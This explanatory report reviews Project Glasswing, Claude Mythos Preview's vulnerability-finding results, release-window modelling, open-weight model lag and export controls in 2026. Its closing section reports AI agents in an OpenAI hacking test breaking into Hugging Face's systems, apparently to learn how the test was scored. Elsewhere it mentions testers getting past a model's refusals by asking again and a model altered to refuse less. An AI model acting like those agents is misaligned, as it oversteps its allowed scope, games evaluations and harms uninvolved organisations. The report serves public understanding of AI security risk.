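Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April with eleven other launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. They could use Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own software and on open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, but did not name them.

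Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for running the model. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups, $2.5 million of it through the Linux Foundation and the rest to the Apache Software Foundation. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 for each million tokens they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced. Partners were to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic would report publicly within 90 days.

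Anthropic expected models this capable to spread soon, possibly to people who would use them carelessly or for attacks, and it wanted defenders to repair the most important software first. It also lacked safeguards strong enough for a public release and planned to test new ones on a less dangerous model. According to Fortune (2026), the company worried that the model could make large AI-driven attacks more likely that year. As evidence of the model's skill, Anthropic cited its discovery of a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it.

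On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, once they had met its security requirements. Many supplied power, water, healthcare or communications, sectors the first group had hardly covered. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. In October it moved the project's members into a broader programme that lets security professionals apply to use its most capable models.

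### The charge that it was marketing

The launch also served Anthropic's business. It drew attention to a model that most customers couldn't buy, and the credits introduced large companies to a product they would later have to pay for. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) called the launch "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Independent tests showed that it was better than other models at the separate skill of writing exploits.

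Daniel Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, called the launch an "amazingly successful marketing stunt". Stenberg leads development of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that is built into billions of devices. heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* reports that he had complained earlier that year about worthless bug reports written by AI. He signed up to use Mythos Preview, but after weeks without access he accepted an offer to have someone else run it on curl. The model found one low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg concluded that the excitement had been mainly marketing, although the model might be slightly better than earlier tools.

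According to OffSeq's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability*, some specialists attributed the result to curl's unusually good security. Later discoveries make that explanation less convincing. Curl's October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that one was significant enough to bring the release forward by a few weeks. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. Programmers may have introduced some of them after the scan in May, but curl probably contained more than one minor flaw at the time, and a single scan can't show whether the model was weak or the search was shallow.

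Anthropic scanned curl again in November with a free service for open-source projects and reported 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that his team accepted five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, because the change it recommended would have created the flaw it warned about.

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% identified something the maintainers considered a vulnerability. The curl project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, and Stenberg didn't know which model Anthropic had used. The result still shows that vulnerability counts depend heavily on who decides what qualifies.

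### Who counted, and what remained unfixed

Mozilla published the most impressive early result. Its Firefox 150 browser, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla had found with an early version of Mythos Preview. A search with an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. Schneier (2026) called the new total "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, two months before he criticised the project.

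This total includes only flaws Mozilla had already fixed. But the difference between 22 and 271 reflects more than the model, because Mozilla's team had been doing this work since February and had time to improve its methods. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also gives other AI models some of the credit for the spring's fixes.

Mozilla said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argued that the number of flaws is finite and that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, he was predicting defensive saturation. The 271 flaws don't show that Firefox is close to saturation, because a better searcher shouldn't find twelve times as many flaws in a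 program that is running out of them. It would be stronger evidence if a later, more capable model searched just as hard and found very little.

On 22 May Anthropic reported that the project's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The partners counted the vulnerabilities themselves, and Anthropic published only a few examples with the total. Cloudflare, which runs networks for other companies' websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it and that almost none of the vulnerabilities had a patch. Coordinated disclosure gave Anthropic a good reason to withhold details, but outsiders couldn't check the total without them.

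Anthropic gave much more detail about a separate search, in which it ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Anthropic's open-source search, by 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| Security firms or Anthropic checked them | 1,752 |
| They turned out to be real | 1,587 |
| Reviewers agreed they were high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported them to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
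| Maintainers patched them | 75 |

The model's reports were mostly correct, but it often rated flaws as more serious than they were. Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 to prove high or critical, assuming that the unchecked reports were as accurate as the checked ones. About 175 of the 530 reports were unchecked because some maintainers asked to receive them immediately.

Maintainers had patched about 14% of the 530 flaws. Most of the flaws were still well within the usual 90-day window, and Anthropic thought it had missed some unannounced patches. Anthropic also acknowledged that it was adding to the work of overloaded maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down. High and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Companies that used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they did not have to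 wait for volunteer maintainers.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counted flaws of every severity and found that maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 that Anthropic had reported, or about 6%. It also said that less than 1% of everything the project had found was patched. It got that lower figure by comparing patches from the open-source search with the partners' 10,000 flaws, which came from different software.

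### A comparison with Chinese firms

Most of these counts came from Anthropic or from organisations working with it. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London used public records instead. A published flaw normally receives an identifier in an international list that gives the date and the affected products. Mosk collected records of 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026, including 720 that appeared only in China's national database. He combined them with two catalogues of flaws that attackers have used.

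Mosk compared 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to makers of home routers. The Chinese firms could not have got the model, because Anthropic has refused since September 2025 to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership. He needed this comparison because the number of flaws might have risen after the launch anyway as AI tools improved.

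The method, known as difference-in-differences, uses firms without access to estimate what would have happened at firms with access if they had not had the model. Suppose firms with access published 100 flaws a month before the launch and 240 afterwards, while firms without access went from 20 to 24. The number at firms without access rose by a fifth, so one would expect firms with access to have reached 120 without the model. They reached 240, so the estimated effect is a doubling.

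Using the six months before and after the launch, Mosk estimated that access raised the Glasswing firms' disclosures by about 120%, or 36 extra flaws a month for a firm that had published 29. This estimate weights every firm equally, but the changes varied widely. Google went from 70 flaws a month before the launch to 671 from June to September, while JPMorganChase published none in the whole period. With more weight on firms that publish more flaws, Mosk estimated that access roughly tripled disclosures.

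Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, so the extra flaws were not mostly trivial. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who may see a file, rose about as much as disclosures of flaws that a crash reveals. The typical delay between reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms were not just publishing old reports.

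The comparison assumes that, without the project, disclosures would have grown at the same rate in both groups. Mosk checked this by rerunning the comparison as if the launch had taken place a year earlier, in April 2025, and found no difference in growth between the groups. But Anthropic chose some of the world's largest software companies, with security teams that could act on thousands of reports, so a smaller firm might gain less. The Chinese firms also had Chinese AI models, so the study measures the advantage over weaker AI rather than over no AI.

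Chinese law also requires companies to report a flaw to a government ministry within two days, and it bars anyone from passing the details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. These rules have applied since 2021, so they affect the numbers both before and after the launch. They would distort the result only if China had tightened them around the time of the launch. Mosk found no sign of this, as the number of flaws that Chinese companies published in their own products rose from 46 per month before the launch to 62 per month after it. He can't rule out that the authorities held back flaws that never reached a public database.

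### How much of the increase came from Mythos Preview

Anthropic's ban also kept Chinese firms from using Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released to its other customers in February 2026. Mosk therefore allowed for a separate jump in that month. This cut the increase he attributed to Mythos Preview from 120% to about 60%, and he found another rise of nearly 60% from February on. The split is rough because the February estimate includes March, when the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview.

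Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large companies outside China, such as Oracle and Intel. The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 40% relative to this group. The comparison covers only the first two months, ending in May, because any of the 26 could have joined in the June expansion. The increase relative to Chinese firms was also smaller in those months than later.

The second group includes Cloudflare, which by Anthropic's account was already using Mythos Preview in the spring. If others among the 26 also had access, the 40% is too low. Public lists also miss some of what defenders gained, because a company that runs its programs on its own servers can often repair them without publishing anything. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs with the model, but Mosk's data contain no Cloudflare flaws for April and May and only about one a month after that.

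The firms' own staff found only some of the flaws. Flaws that Mosk could attribute to a firm's own team rose from about 4 a month to 32 at the average Glasswing firm, which accounts for about a third of the total increase. Reports from outsiders tripled from 18 to 54, and most came from people who had no credited flaws in 2024. Independent researchers had no access to Mythos Preview, so the model is unlikely to explain all of this growth.

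### Repairs and outside researchers

More discoveries could have slowed repairs, as they did among the volunteers in Anthropic's open-source search. Mosk checked this using flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and records when it reports each one to the software's maker. The Glasswing firms fixed these flaws as quickly as before, and Mosk estimates that a slowdown of more than 13% is unlikely. The groups that package Linux for users also kept up, with a typical delay of one day.

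These figures cover only flaws that have been fixed and published. Mosk's estimate amounts to about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms, or around 2,800 in six months, while Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws by May. Some of the difference may be flaws in private systems, which never appear in public lists, and Anthropic's total covers more partners than Mosk studied. But some could be flaws still waiting to be fixed, which Mosk's measure of repair speed would not detect.

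Mosk also tracked 7,237 outside researchers who had found at least one flaw in 2024. Many earn bounties from software companies, which pay only the first person to report a flaw. After the launch, they faced competition from the companies' own teams, which now had a much better tool.

A researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than one who had never worked on it, but about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. The chance of reporting anything in a given month stayed the same, so these researchers seem to have moved to other code instead of giving up. That would spread some of the benefit to software the model had not reached.

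The 57% decline is small in absolute terms because most researchers report few flaws. For a researcher who had worked mainly on Glasswing code, it amounts to about one fewer flaw reported there every two years. These researchers' reports were also falling gradually during 2025, so part of the decline may have begun before the launch.

### Whether attackers lost anything

Attackers can learn where to look from a published flaw, so more disclosures could have led to more attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. Mosk found that this share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms after the launch. At first sight, this suggests that defenders had made attackers' work much harder.

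But the share also falls if defenders publish more flaws, say 2,500 instead of 1,000, and attackers do what they did before.

| | Flaws published | Flaws exploited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 14 | 1.4% |
| After, if attackers ignore every added flaw | 2,500 | 14 | 0.56% |
| After, if attackers use the added flaws at the old rate | 2,500 | 35 | 1.4% |
| After, if defenders also stop half the old attacks | 2,500 | 7 | 0.28% |

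Mosk's result leaves a share of about 0.5%, close to the share in the second row, where defenders have prevented nothing. The margin of error is also wide, with a 95% interval for the fall that runs from less than 0.1 percentage points to the whole 1.4.

Only the number of exploited flaws can distinguish these cases, and Mosk found that it did not change. Of the Glasswing firms' flaws published each month, attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months, both before and after the launch. Mosk concludes that the lower share "reflects dilution" and calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". He makes a stronger claim in his abstract, that frontier AI helped defenders fix more flaws before attackers exploited them. This is true of the added flaws, but it doesn't show that attackers would ever have used them.

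The steady count is still useful evidence against the fear that more disclosures would bring more attacks. The added flaws looked about as dangerous as earlier ones, judging by the daily forecasts that FIRST, the forum for response teams, publishes for each flaw. Researchers also published working exploit code for them about as often. If attackers had exploited the added flaws at the old rate, as in the third row, the number exploited would have risen by two thirds or more, in line with the number disclosed.

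The evidence against this is stronger for the first three months after publication than for the first month alone. Over three months, Mosk's estimates allow anything from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of just under 40%, so attackers probably did not use the added flaws at the old rate. Over the first month, the number could have more than doubled. These counts come from the comparison with large firms outside China, so they include only flaws published by the end of May. Chinese firms were less suitable here because evidence of attacks on their products typically appears 175 days after publication, compared with the same day for the Glasswing firms.

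Zero-days are flaws that attackers were using before the software's maker announced them, so they test more directly whether defenders found flaws first. The share of the Glasswing firms' published flaws that were zero-days fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms and about 60% relative to the other large firms, but the number of zero-days again did not change.

Mosk points out that the share of zero-days would fall almost automatically. Companies often learn of a zero-day because somebody notices an attack, whereas scanning code mostly finds flaws that nobody is exploiting. Adding thousands of these flaws to the total lowers the share of zero-days even if attackers have just as many as before. If defenders had found attackers' secret flaws first, the number of zero-days should eventually have fallen too.

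It may be too early to see such a fall. Attackers had probably prepared most of the zero-days they used in April and May before the launch. The Glasswing firms also have only about four a month, so we would expect eight over those two months. Even if nothing had changed, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing four or fewer, so a halving would be hard to distinguish from chance. The benefit may also come later, if criminals get a comparable model and search for flaws that defenders have already fixed.

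That benefit depends on users installing the fixes, and Mosk has no data on whether they did. Before the launch, Microsoft published about 100 flaws a month, and from June to September it published about 590 a month. It bundles most fixes into monthly updates, so its customers don't have six times as many updates to install. But a customer who skips an update now leaves far more published flaws unpatched.

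## How long a head start lasts and who is left outside it

The companies in Project Glasswing would keep their advantage only until attackers could use a comparable model. Anthropic could decide when to sell Mythos Preview to everyone, but it could not control when its competitors would finish their own models.

### The models that followed

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
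| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber (OpenAI) | Vetted security firms, organisations and researchers |
| About 23 April | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Customers, with safeguards |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber (OpenAI) | Selected users, in a limited preview |
| June | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China) | Anyone, as an open-weight model |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 (Moonshot, China) | Customers at first, with the weights promised by 27 July |
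| August | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Anyone, as an open-weight model |
| September to December | GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Customers, with safeguards |

GPT-5.4-Cyber came out a week after Anthropic's announcement, and many people took it for a reply. The programmer Willison (2026) called it "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos", and SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) described a race in AI defence. But Willison also noted that OpenAI had started its vetted-access programme in February, which he had missed. OpenAI had been testing Codex Security, a tool that scans code and proposes fixes, for six months, and said it was preparing for stronger models expected within a few months, so the programme was already due. OpenAI may still have brought the announcement forward, because GPT-5.4-Cyber was a variant of an existing model, which a company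 can produce fairly quickly. Nobody has published an earlier plan that would show whether it did.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 about 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, according to the date in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Training and testing a new model takes months, so OpenAI must have been building it before the announcement. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, and that AISI concluded the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. Measured by the two dates, Anthropic led its main rival by about two weeks. The defenders' head start lasted longer, because criminals who wanted to use GPT-5.5 had to get past its safeguards.

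By December OpenAI's models had gone well beyond Mythos Preview. AISI called the rate of progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that it would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Each jump gives whoever has access a new head start, even if the previous one has run out.

The Chinese releases are harder to explain. DeepSeek released its open-weight model V4-Pro in about April, too early to be a reply to Mythos Preview. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports the results of British and American government testing, came out on 23 July, four days before the planned release, leaving little time to act on the findings. But no public evidence shows that Moonshot or Z.ai hurried because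 of a rival, and both had published open-weight models before.

### How far behind the open models are

Open-weight models matter most for the length of the head start because nobody can withdraw them after release or monitor how people use them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares recent open models with older closed ones that did equally well in the institute's tests. It puts open models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025.

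Epoch AI estimates that a newer model's head start over open-weight models in cyber lasts six to seven months, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's separate exercises | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's separate exercises | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
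| GLM-5.2 | AISI's simulated company network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index of cyber tests | – | 6 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's test of writing exploits | Claude Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 months |

These figures describe the best open models. On the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model at hacking. AISI also warns that its estimate can't predict how soon open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

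The last row of the table bears on that jump. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Chance could easily explain the difference. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was arguing that the release was dangerous, so it had a reason to stress the similarity. But it also reported a weaker result for the Chinese model on a second test, where it took full control of a program in only 4% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had not done so in any of them.

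Kimi K3 had done much worse at writing exploits only a month earlier. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that it took full control in none of the 41 tasks set by British and American testers, while the best closed models averaged 20. On AISI's simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released five months before it. Kimi K3 also took over the whole network once in ten attempts, which no model had done before Mythos Preview, though a single success may have been luck. The lag can therefore be from three months to more than six, depending on the result.

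The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 may be weak at exploits because of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If developers who are behind rely on distillation, restricting access to a stronger model also slows them down, because they can't collect its answers.

The open models' safeguards did little to make up for their shorter lag. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, but the testers usually got its help by asking again. The open models were also cheaper to run. A long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

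### How long a developer should wait

A lab that restricts a model has to decide for how long. Landolt and colleagues treat this decision as a game. The lab moves first by announcing a release window, which is the number of weeks that attackers have only the previous model. It can also give attackers and defenders the new model at the same time, or keep it from everyone.

The attacker then races to build an exploit, and the defender a patch, for the same few flaws, each attempting one step a week. An attacker with a working exploit does damage every week, but once a patch is out, the damage shrinks over the nine weeks users take to install it.

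The paper's success rates give these average times for a single flaw:

| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit | Defender publishes a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | Week 11.7 | Week 13.2 |
| Both have Mythos Preview | Week 7.1 | Week 10.2 |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | Week 11.7 | Week 10.2 |

When both sides move to Mythos Preview, the defender saves three weeks but the attacker saves more than four and a half, so the exploit exists three weeks before the patch instead of a week and a half. This is partly because the estimated gains from Mythos Preview are larger for finding and exploiting flaws than for repairing them. If only the defender has the new model, the patch comes out a week and a half before the exploit.

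Equal access therefore helps the attacker more in this comparison, although it also speeds up the defender's work. In the full simulations, which include luck and several flaws at once, the two effects nearly cancelled out over five generations of models.

Early access helped much more. With two flaws to deal with, the best window for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, which reduced defenders' losses by 3.48 units compared with immediate release. One unit is the damage from a week of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched. Keeping the model from attackers for all 48 weeks of the simulation would have reduced losses by about 3.75 units, so the 24-week window gave more than nine-tenths of that benefit in half the time.

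Landolt and colleagues assume that the lab loses 0.05 for each week of delay, so a 24-week delay means a loss of 1.2 and leaves a net gain of about 2.3. They had no data on what labs lose by waiting, and chose a value at which the decision is not obvious. If the lab lost 0.15 a week instead, the same delay would mean a loss of 3.6, more than it saved, and the lab would do better with a shorter delay or none.

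The length of the window also depends on how much work the defender has. In Landolt and colleagues' model, the best window is 24 weeks when the defender has two flaws to deal with and 12 weeks when there is only one. Neither number is a recommendation, because real software makers have far more flaws and many people to work on them at the same time. The researchers say their model identifies a good strategy, not a precise duration.

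### How much depends on the estimated success rates

All the success rates are estimates by GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that played the roles of five security experts. To check how much the estimates mattered, Landolt and colleagues varied them at random, by about as much as the simulated experts had disagreed. Early access for defenders remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of the trials, depending on the pair of models.

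This check can't detect a mistake that all five experts share, which is likely when one model plays them all. For instance, the estimates imply that Mythos Preview takes almost four weeks on average to write an exploit once it has found a flaw, but Carlini and colleagues described an exploit for a known flaw that it wrote in half a day. If the older model could also write exploits within a week, an attacker restricted to it would be ready after five and a half weeks, long before the patch in week ten, and early access would help defenders much less.

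Landolt and colleagues argue that early access brings a benefit whatever the estimates, which affect only its size. That is mostly true, but partly because early access can't do any harm in their model, where nobody steals the new AI model and no partner misuses it. Their model also has only one defender, who always has access, so it can't show what happens to organisations that a lab leaves out. The researchers leave differences between defenders, and competition between labs, to future work.

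### What a second developer would change

Suppose a rival gives everyone a comparable model in week *R*. The defenders' head start then ends in week *R* or when the first lab's window closes, whichever comes first. The first lab's payoff changes from *u*(*W*) − *cW* to

*u*(min(*W*, *R*)) − *cW*.

Waiting beyond week *R* costs the lab money and protects nobody. Mythos Preview's 24-week window would have run until 22 September, but GLM-5.3 came out in August. If GLM-5.3 really was comparable to Mythos Preview, the last few weeks of the window would have added little protection.

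A lab rarely knows *R* in advance. Suppose the twelfth week of waiting would reduce losses by 0.08 and cost the lab 0.05. Without a rival, the lab should wait. But if a rival has a 5% chance of releasing its model each week, the head start has only a 54% chance of lasting 12 weeks. The expected benefit of the twelfth week is then about 0.04, which is less than its cost, so a lab that has to fix its window in advance should choose a shorter one.

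A lab that can decide week by week has less reason to hurry. If no rival has released anything by the end of week 11, there is a 95% chance that none will in week 12, and waiting is still worthwhile. Losing customers to the rival is a greater danger to the window, because it raises *c* and may lead the lab to release first even though it cares about the harm. A promise from the rival to wait would help, but the most impatient developer would still determine how long the window lasts for all of them.

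A rival programme can help defenders without shortening their head start if it also restricts access to its models. When OpenAI gave vetted defenders its own models, more people could search for flaws, and attackers gained only if they got through the checks. A competing open-weight release, however, ends the defenders' advantage.

### One flaw, week by week

This example uses invented dates to show why a few months' difference in the lag matters so much. Defenders get a new model in week 0.

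| Week | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | Defenders find a flaw |
| 10 | The software's maker publishes a fix |
| 17 | Attackers get a comparable open-weight model, if the lag is four months |
| 22 | Most users have installed the fix |
| 30 | Attackers get a comparable open-weight model, if the lag is seven months |

If the lag is seven months, the copy arrives eight weeks after most users are safe, but if it is four months, the copy arrives in week 17, five weeks before they are. If users install the fix at a steady rate from week 10 to week 22, about 42% of the machines are still open to attack in week 17.

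In this example it takes 18 weeks to get from finding a flaw to having most machines patched. With a seven-month lag, defenders can close every flaw they find in the first 12 weeks. With a four-month lag, they can't close even a flaw they find on the first day in time. Faster patching can make up for the shorter head start. If installation took four weeks instead of 12, the whole process would take ten weeks, and defenders with a four-month lag could close every flaw they found in the first seven.

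The example assumes that attackers do nothing until they have a copy of the new model. But a published fix can show even a weaker model where to look for flaws. Epoch AI tested this with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). Firefox's programmers work in public, so anyone can read a fix before users receive it. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of the browser and the changes programmers had made since. It identified the security fixes and worked out how to exploit the flaws they repaired. It then combined these with another, unpublished flaw to escape the sandbox, which keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer.

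The resulting attack could read a file on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious page. It worked on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. It took 12 to 48 hours to develop and cost about $1,000. Mozilla fixed the unpublished flaw on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. The same method failed against Chrome, although the researchers spent about $100,000.

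Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page and then do something useful with the files. But the test shows that the period between writing a fix and delivering it is dangerous in itself. Epoch AI advised software makers to shorten this period and to avoid publishing fixes together when an attacker could combine the flaws.

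### Organisations that patch late

An organisation that installs the fix in week 40 is exposed whether the copy arrives in week 17 or week 30. Trailing-edge organisations, with old software and few security staff, are the most likely to be this late. A British government survey cited in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

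The paper argues that such neglect may have been a reasonable risk. Because skilled attackers were scarce, they concentrated on victims likely to pay, and a small firm could expect most of them to ignore it. If an attack on a small manufacturer takes $5,000 worth of skilled work and brings in $1,000 on average, no sensible criminal would attempt it. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the same firm becomes worth attacking, even though its computers haven't changed.

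Trailing-edge organisations get some benefit from a restricted release. A small firm that uses iPhones or keeps its files on Google's servers receives the fixes Apple and Google make. But many firms run programs written just for them, which no Glasswing partner will search for flaws. According to the paper, firms typically don't spend much more on security until after an attack. They also have too little reason to spend beforehand, because customers bear much of the losses when criminals steal their data.

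Giving these organisations a powerful model would not help much if nobody there had time to use it. The NCSC's advice in December included steps that don't require such a model, such as disconnecting services that don't need the internet and keeping tested backups, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. These steps limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet, so they help even organisations that get no head start. But they still take staff and money, which trailing-edge organisations lack.

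### Unpaid maintainers

Volunteers who maintain open-source software may know their code better than anyone, but a lab can leave them out when it chooses partners. Stenberg waited weeks for access to Mythos Preview and never got it. OpenAI reported in April that its free scanning service had reached over 1,000 open-source projects. It also said Codex Security had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 high or critical vulnerabilities, though this is OpenAI's own count and includes software outside those projects.

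Free scanning gives volunteers the same information as large companies, but also more reports to check. Some volunteers had already asked Anthropic to slow down. For a project with one weekend maintainer, money or a second programmer may help more than early access. If a scan finds 20 real flaws and the maintainer can fix two a week, the last fix comes ten weeks after the scan, and users still have to install it.

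### Countries that can lose access

A government can also take a head start away. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner, even one inside the United States, access to its Mythos models or to Fable, a more widely available model. Woodward and Rogoyski write that Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from other users quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone. Reports suggested that the government acted because somebody had found a way round the models' safeguards.

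Ten days earlier, Anthropic had extended Project Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries. On 26 June the government exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence for Mythos, but otherwise restricted it to approved American institutions. Fable became available abroad again on 1 July, with stricter safeguards. The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but the French president warned that Europe couldn't build on models that another country might switch off overnight.

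Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States kept the power to deny other countries its GPS signal, and Europe, though an ally, built its own system, Galileo. Few countries could build their own advanced AI models. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for the most advanced models, and the cost of training one grows two- to threefold or more each year.

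They recommend that other countries negotiate guarantees of access, share resources with their neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve, since no foreign government can switch off a copy they already have. But China could stop its companies from publishing new open-weight models. American restrictions meant to keep hacking skills from spreading may increase demand for the models that are hardest to control.

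Companies can also exclude whole countries, as Anthropic did when it stopped serving Chinese-owned firms. This may keep the model from some attackers, but it also leaves flaws unfixed in Chinese routers and phones that people elsewhere use.

### Whether more people should have access

OpenAI argues for wider access because it thinks it is neither practical nor appropriate for a lab to choose the defenders. It wants to verify users by objective criteria, increasingly with automatic checks, and give more freedom to those who prove more about their identity. A regional hospital or a two-person security firm could then qualify without knowing anyone at the lab. OpenAI can also cut off a user who turns out to be an attacker. It may limit access for customers who don't let it keep records of their use, because it couldn't notice misuse without those records.

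AISI acknowledges that open-weight models let an organisation keep its data private and rely on a tool that no supplier can change or withdraw. That matters to a bank that is not allowed to send its code abroad, and to a country worried about another export order. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, goes further, arguing that open models provide balance between attackers and defenders.

But AISI points out that publishing a model's weights is irreversible. Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3 to refuse fewer harmful requests while still doing most of its normal work. Landolt and colleagues' result also counts against giving everyone access at once.

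Vetted access avoids some of these dangers, but its value depends on who joins. Suppose a programme admits 1,000 more defenders and ten attackers. If the defenders mostly search software that others have already searched, while the attackers find flaws in neglected software, the programme could do more harm than good. It probably helps if the new defenders include the people who maintain that neglected software. OpenAI publishes the number of approved users in round figures, but readers can't tell from these which case applies.

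The months after GLM-5.3's release were the first test of what happens when anyone can have a model roughly as capable as Mythos Preview. More than a month after Z.ai published the weights, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed, and he wrote that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been "more or less fine". A rush of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people called "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it.

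Neither observation settles the argument. A quiet month is weak evidence of safety, because attackers may need time to prepare and victims may not notice an attack. Disclosures of flaws can also be a sign that defenders are finding them, and Lambert does not show that GLM-5.3 caused the rush of disclosures. To judge the effect of its release, investigators would have to establish which model attackers used and whether they could have done the same without it. Identifying the model is especially hard when it is open-weight.

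## Incidents, pauses and attempts to slow the race in 2026

In 2026, AI companies' own models broke into some outside organisations' systems during tests. Unlike in attacks by criminals or governments, nobody had chosen these organisations as targets.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could hack, and on 20 July it concluded that the attackers were probably its own (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in the test joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

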